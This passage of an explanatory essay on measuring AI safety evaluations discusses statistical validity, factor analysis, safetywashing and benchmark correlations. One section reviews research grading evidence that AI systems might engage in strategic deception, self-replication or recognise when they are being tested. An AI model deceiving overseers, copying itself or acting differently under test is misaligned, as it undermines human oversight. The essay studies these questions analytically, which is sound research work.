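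This correction works best for frequent harms. A company can count how often users ask for abusive text, but it can't count the people seriously trying to make a pathogen, and one success could outweigh everything else. In one example, Yu and colleagues estimated that harmful outputs would cost a medium-sized platform roughly $10,000 a year in liability, under typical assumptions about severity. Such an average is almost no help in judging a rare catastrophe.

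### Grading the evidence on loss of control

The reviews by Bean and Yu and their colleagues counted good and bad practices. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) went further and graded what individual studies had established. The paper uses "loss of control" to mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system.

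They identified eight properties that could contribute to this, including autonomous replication, strategic deception and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances). They then assessed 19 studies, some for more than one property, making 25 assessments in total. For each assessment, three authors separately graded construct validity, content validity and external validity (whether the findings hold outside the experiment), and settled differences by majority vote.

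| Type of validity | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External | 0 | 24 | 1 |

Fixed rules turned the grades into a verdict. A single "insufficient" grade made the evidence "speculative". If most grades were "caution", the verdict on the property was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the evidence. If most were "reasonable", it was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". Uuk and colleagues stress that these labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the property is.

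Six properties were rated weakly plausible, including strategic deception, which had the most evidence. Situational awareness was rated weakly implausible, and autonomous replication was rated speculative.

The replication verdict shows a weakness of the method. It rests on the 2025 Fudan study, which counted as evidence for the property, and RepliBench, which counted as evidence against it. Both received "reasonable" for construct validity, so under the rules they cancelled out. But the Fudan study tested copying to an available machine, while RepliBench tested spreading across the internet. If Uuk and colleagues had treated these as separate abilities, the two studies would not have contradicted each other.

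Uuk and colleagues' verdict on situational awareness depended heavily on how strictly they graded. Harsher grading changed it to "highly implausible", and more generous grading could have changed it to "weakly plausible". The verdict is also out of date, because they searched for studies only up to August 2025, before the measurements suggesting that later Claude models often recognise tests.

Their selection favoured influential studies, which are more likely to report striking behaviour. They point out that this should have made the evidence look stronger, yet no property was rated above "weakly plausible". The graders also saw AI-written notes on each study's weaknesses, so their three votes may have been less independent than they seem.

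Nobody can check whether the rules give correct verdicts, because there is no independent measure of how plausible loss of control is. For the same reason, Uuk and colleagues left criterion validity out of their grades. Their rubric still improves on an unexplained expert opinion, because a critic can change one grade or rule and see how that affects the result.

### What a company now expects of a test

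Companies have begun to use similar standards in their own guidance. Anthropic warned in *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". When the company calls a model safer than the previous one, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built.

The guide is about behaviour more than capability. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. One of its examples is whether a model responds well to a user who asks for the right dose of a drug. A model that knew how to make a pathogen but always refused to explain it could do very well on such a test and still have a dangerous capability.

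Anthropic is offering $5 million in grants for tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing, and has also published its criteria for these tests in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*. It wants applicants to state precisely what they are measuring, cite evidence for it and note gaps in that evidence. It also wants them to count unnecessary refusals as failures, since otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

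These documents show that defining a construct is now done in company practice, but they are not evidence that Anthropic's tests for biological weapons or hacking meet the same standard.

### Comparing a test with other tests

An expert may suspect that a test measures the wrong thing without being able to show it. In one study reviewed by Uuk and colleagues, scores on a set of questions about situational awareness correlated moderately with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, so the questions may have partly measured general ability.

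To check convergent and discriminant validity, researchers run the same models on several tests, some meant to measure the same construct and others meant to measure different ones. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if the scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Tests of the same construct should correlate highly with each other (convergent validity) and less with tests of other constructs (discriminant validity).

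The correlations below are invented. Imagine that 40 models took a "bioweapons" test, another biology test about fixing failed experiments, and enough other benchmarks to give each model a score for general ability.

| Invented correlations | Bioweapons test | Failed-experiments test | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons test | 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Failed-experiments test | 0.75 | 1 | 0.80 |
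| General ability | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.75 between the two biology tests looks like good convergent validity. But the bioweapons test tracks general ability even more closely, at 0.90. Both biology scores may simply rise as models improve at everything. A partial correlation estimates what the two tests still have in common once general ability is held constant:

(0.75 − 0.90 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.80²)) ≈ 0.11

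Almost nothing is left, so the table gives no good reason to think that the bioweapons test measures a specifically biological ability. A company could also predict about 81% of the variation in bioweapons scores (0.90²) from general ability alone.

A correlation between test scores and general ability does not show that the models are harmless. Correlations describe only how models differ from one another, so they would be the same if every model were dangerous or if none were. If general ability is what makes a model useful to someone building a weapon, a test that tracks general ability also tracks the danger.

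The comparison of 0.75 with 0.90 also doesn't prove that the biology tests share nothing beyond general ability. If they had correlated at 0.85, the bioweapons test would still have tracked general ability more closely than it tracked the other biology test, but the partial correlation would have been about 0.50. With only 40 models, the observed partial correlation of 0.11 has a 95% interval from about −0.21 to 0.42.

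Random error could also produce this pattern. A general ability score averages many benchmarks, so most of the random error cancels out, while a single short test has much more. If random error accounts for 30% of the variation on the failed-experiments test, no other test can be expected to correlate with it above about 0.84 (√0.7). The bioweapons test may therefore correlate more strongly with general ability than with the failed-experiments test partly because general ability is measured more precisely.

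An experiment can separate knowledge of biology from general ability more convincingly than further correlations can. Researchers could use unlearning to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, as the WMDP paper did. If the model's bioweapons score then fell sharply while its general ability barely changed, the test would have to be measuring something besides general ability.

### Extracting common factors

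With many tests, comparing every pair becomes unmanageable. Twelve tests have 66 pairs. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could have produced all the correlations. In its simplest form, each score is

score = loading × factor + error

where the loading is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and the error covers everything peculiar to that test. If a single factor is at work, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. In the invented example, loadings of 0.92 for the bioweapons test, 0.82 for the failed-experiments test and 0.98 for general ability reproduce all three correlations. That is not strong evidence for a single factor, because three loadings can nearly always be chosen to fit three positive correlations. Researchers need more tests before the model can fail.

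Researchers using factor analysis must also decide how many factors to keep. A common method, parallel analysis, repeats the analysis on random numbers and keeps only the factors that explain more variation than the corresponding factors from the random data.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) reported an early and much-discussed result using a related method. It reduced each model's scores on standard capability benchmarks to a single number, then correlated that number with the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Many safety scores correlated strongly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

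The result has a different meaning for dangerous-capability evaluations. When a model's safety score rises with its general ability, the developer may be claiming safety progress it hasn't made. A bioweapons score that rises with general ability may reflect a real increase in danger, but the test would add little to what a general benchmark already showed.

Studies of ordinary benchmarks have also found a strong common factor, but they disagree about how many other factors there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes one team that found three factors among 29 models and another that studied 591 models and settled on two, one of which affected every benchmark. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a third team that found eight factors among 60 models. Much of the disagreement comes from the rules for deciding how many factors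 to keep, so the number of abilities a study reports is partly the researchers' choice.

### Separating capability from model size

Kearns suspected that the dominant factor was often a stand-in for model size. Larger models tend to score better on almost everything, a pattern described by formulas called scaling laws. Methods from psychology don't account for model size because people have no equivalent of a parameter count.

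Kearns saw a complementary flaw in each of the two existing approaches. Factor models allow for errors peculiar to each benchmark, such as an awkward answer format, but they ignore size. A method called observational scaling laws takes size into account, but it summarises the scores in a way that treats all of their variation as capability, including the effects of an awkward format. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines the two:

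capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + the model's own deviation

adjusted score = loading × capability + error peculiar to the benchmark

Two models of the same size can therefore differ in ability, and a model can do badly on one benchmark for reasons unrelated to ability. The score adjustment accounts for guessing and for scores levelling off at the top and bottom of the scale.

Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 downloadable models on 19 sets of reasoning problems. The average correlation between sets was 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. Model size therefore explained some of the overlap between tests, but not most of it.

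In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns presents this as removing a dominant factor that had mostly reflected size. But Kearns also ran a version with the adjusted scores and no term for size, and it gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). The dominant factor therefore split because of the adjustment to the scores, not because of the term for size.

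The models that included a term for size did better than those without it on two standard measures that reward a good fit and penalise complexity, but slightly worse on measures of fit alone.

To compare predictions, Kearns held back each set of problems in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the lower-scoring 80% of models to predict the results of the top 20%.

| Method | Average squared error (lower is better) |
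|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.56 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |

Both methods that used other test scores did far better than size alone, so capability involves more than size. The advantage of Kearns's model over observational scaling laws is much less certain. It was not statistically significant (P = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one set of problems about the order of events. Kearns's model made better predictions for 12 of the 19 sets. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would do better on at least 12 sets about 36% of the time.

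The idea is still useful for testing dangerous capabilities. If a small model scores much higher on a bioweapons test than its size would predict, something other than general scaling is probably responsible, such as specialised training data. A company should want to know this even if the score is below its cut-off. But the leading companies don't usually publish parameter counts, so outsiders can rarely do this calculation for the models that matter most.

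### When two statistical tests disagree

Zhu used release date instead of size. The data came from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered 12 benchmarks. Four were "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require several tools. Zhu wanted to know whether these four measured anything that a general score would miss, and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before analysing the data. Only 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) had scores on all 12.

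Zhu's structural test found that the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. The strongest factor explained as much variation as about 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks. The second explained only as much as 0.91 of a benchmark, less than the 1.57 that random data of the same size could reach, so the test kept only the first factor.

In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either each model's average score or three factors. Zhu recalculated the factors each time without the scores being predicted. For the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero.

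The structural test found no separate economic ability, while the predictive test found that one general score was not enough. Both results can be right. Suppose pupils' marks in every subject depend mostly on general ability and slightly on how fast they write. Among 96 pupils, writing speed might explain too little to be distinguished from random variation as a separate factor, but including it could still slightly improve predictions of essay marks.

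The tests also measure different things. Zhu's three factors improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks too, by slightly more on average than for the four economic ones. The scores therefore reflected more than one ability, but the result did not show that the extra ability was specifically economic. Zhu would have had to hide all four economic benchmarks at once to test that, and did not. The result also depended on the prediction method. The single average did better than the factors with methods based on decision trees, though these methods were less accurate overall.

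Zhu recommends that benchmark developers run both tests. Passing both would suggest that a benchmark measures something new. Passing only the predictive test would suggest that it shares something with other benchmarks beyond general ability. Failing both would suggest that it mostly measures the general progress of AI.

That last interpretation could be badly wrong for a new kind of dangerous-capability evaluation. If a test measured an ability unlike anything else on the leaderboard, it would fail both checks. The other benchmarks would predict it poorly however many factors they were reduced to, and there would be no similar tests for it to form a factor with. Zhu acknowledges that such a benchmark needs comparison with an outcome outside the leaderboard.

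### Predicting an outcome outside the tests

To check criterion validity, researchers choose an outcome that matters, measure it for many models, and use some of those models to estimate how test scores relate to it. They then use test scores to predict the outcome for the remaining models. These predictions should beat those from a general-ability score, because otherwise the specialised test adds no predictive value. Epoch AI's study of its own staff's tasks provides such an outcome for AI research. In biology, the outcome could be how often novices succeed in a laboratory with each model's help.

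The main obstacle is the small number of models. If researchers ran laboratory trials for ten models and found a correlation of 0.6 between test scores and novices' success, the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the test could predict success very well or not at all. With 96 models the interval would be 0.45 to 0.71, but researchers are unlikely to run laboratory trials for that many.

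Large collections of models contain less information than their size suggests, because many of the models are closely related. The leaderboard that Kearns used listed 4,576 models but only 64 basic designs, and many developers make a new model by training an existing one further. An earlier team took 3,862 models from a version of the same leaderboard and kept 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. A correlation of 0.64 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.66 if it came from 4,395 independent models, but about 0.47 to 0.77 if those models provided only as much information as 64 independent ones.

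Release dates can create correlations between unrelated abilities. Suppose scores on a biology test and a hacking test each correlate at 0.8 with release date and have nothing else in common. The two sets of scores will correlate at 0.64 with each other (0.8 × 0.8), but would not correlate at all among models released in the same month. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the strongest factor. Zhu does not treat that half as mere error, since newer models really are better.

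Selective reporting can have the opposite effect. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, so the published scores are not a fair sample. If two tests correlate at 0.8 across all models, and the released models vary only half as much on one of them, the correlation among released models will be about 0.55. A test could therefore look like a poor guide mainly because the weak models are missing. Companies also choose which results to publish, and may leave out a test that makes a model look dangerous or unimpressive.

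No AI model has caused a catastrophe. Because this outcome is the same for every model, researchers can't calculate how it correlates with test scores. They can use statistics to check how well scores predict lesser outcomes, such as success with a harmless virus or break-ins at companies that have agreed to be attacked. Experts would then have to judge whether those outcomes are similar enough to a catastrophe, and they would have no past cases against which to check their judgement.
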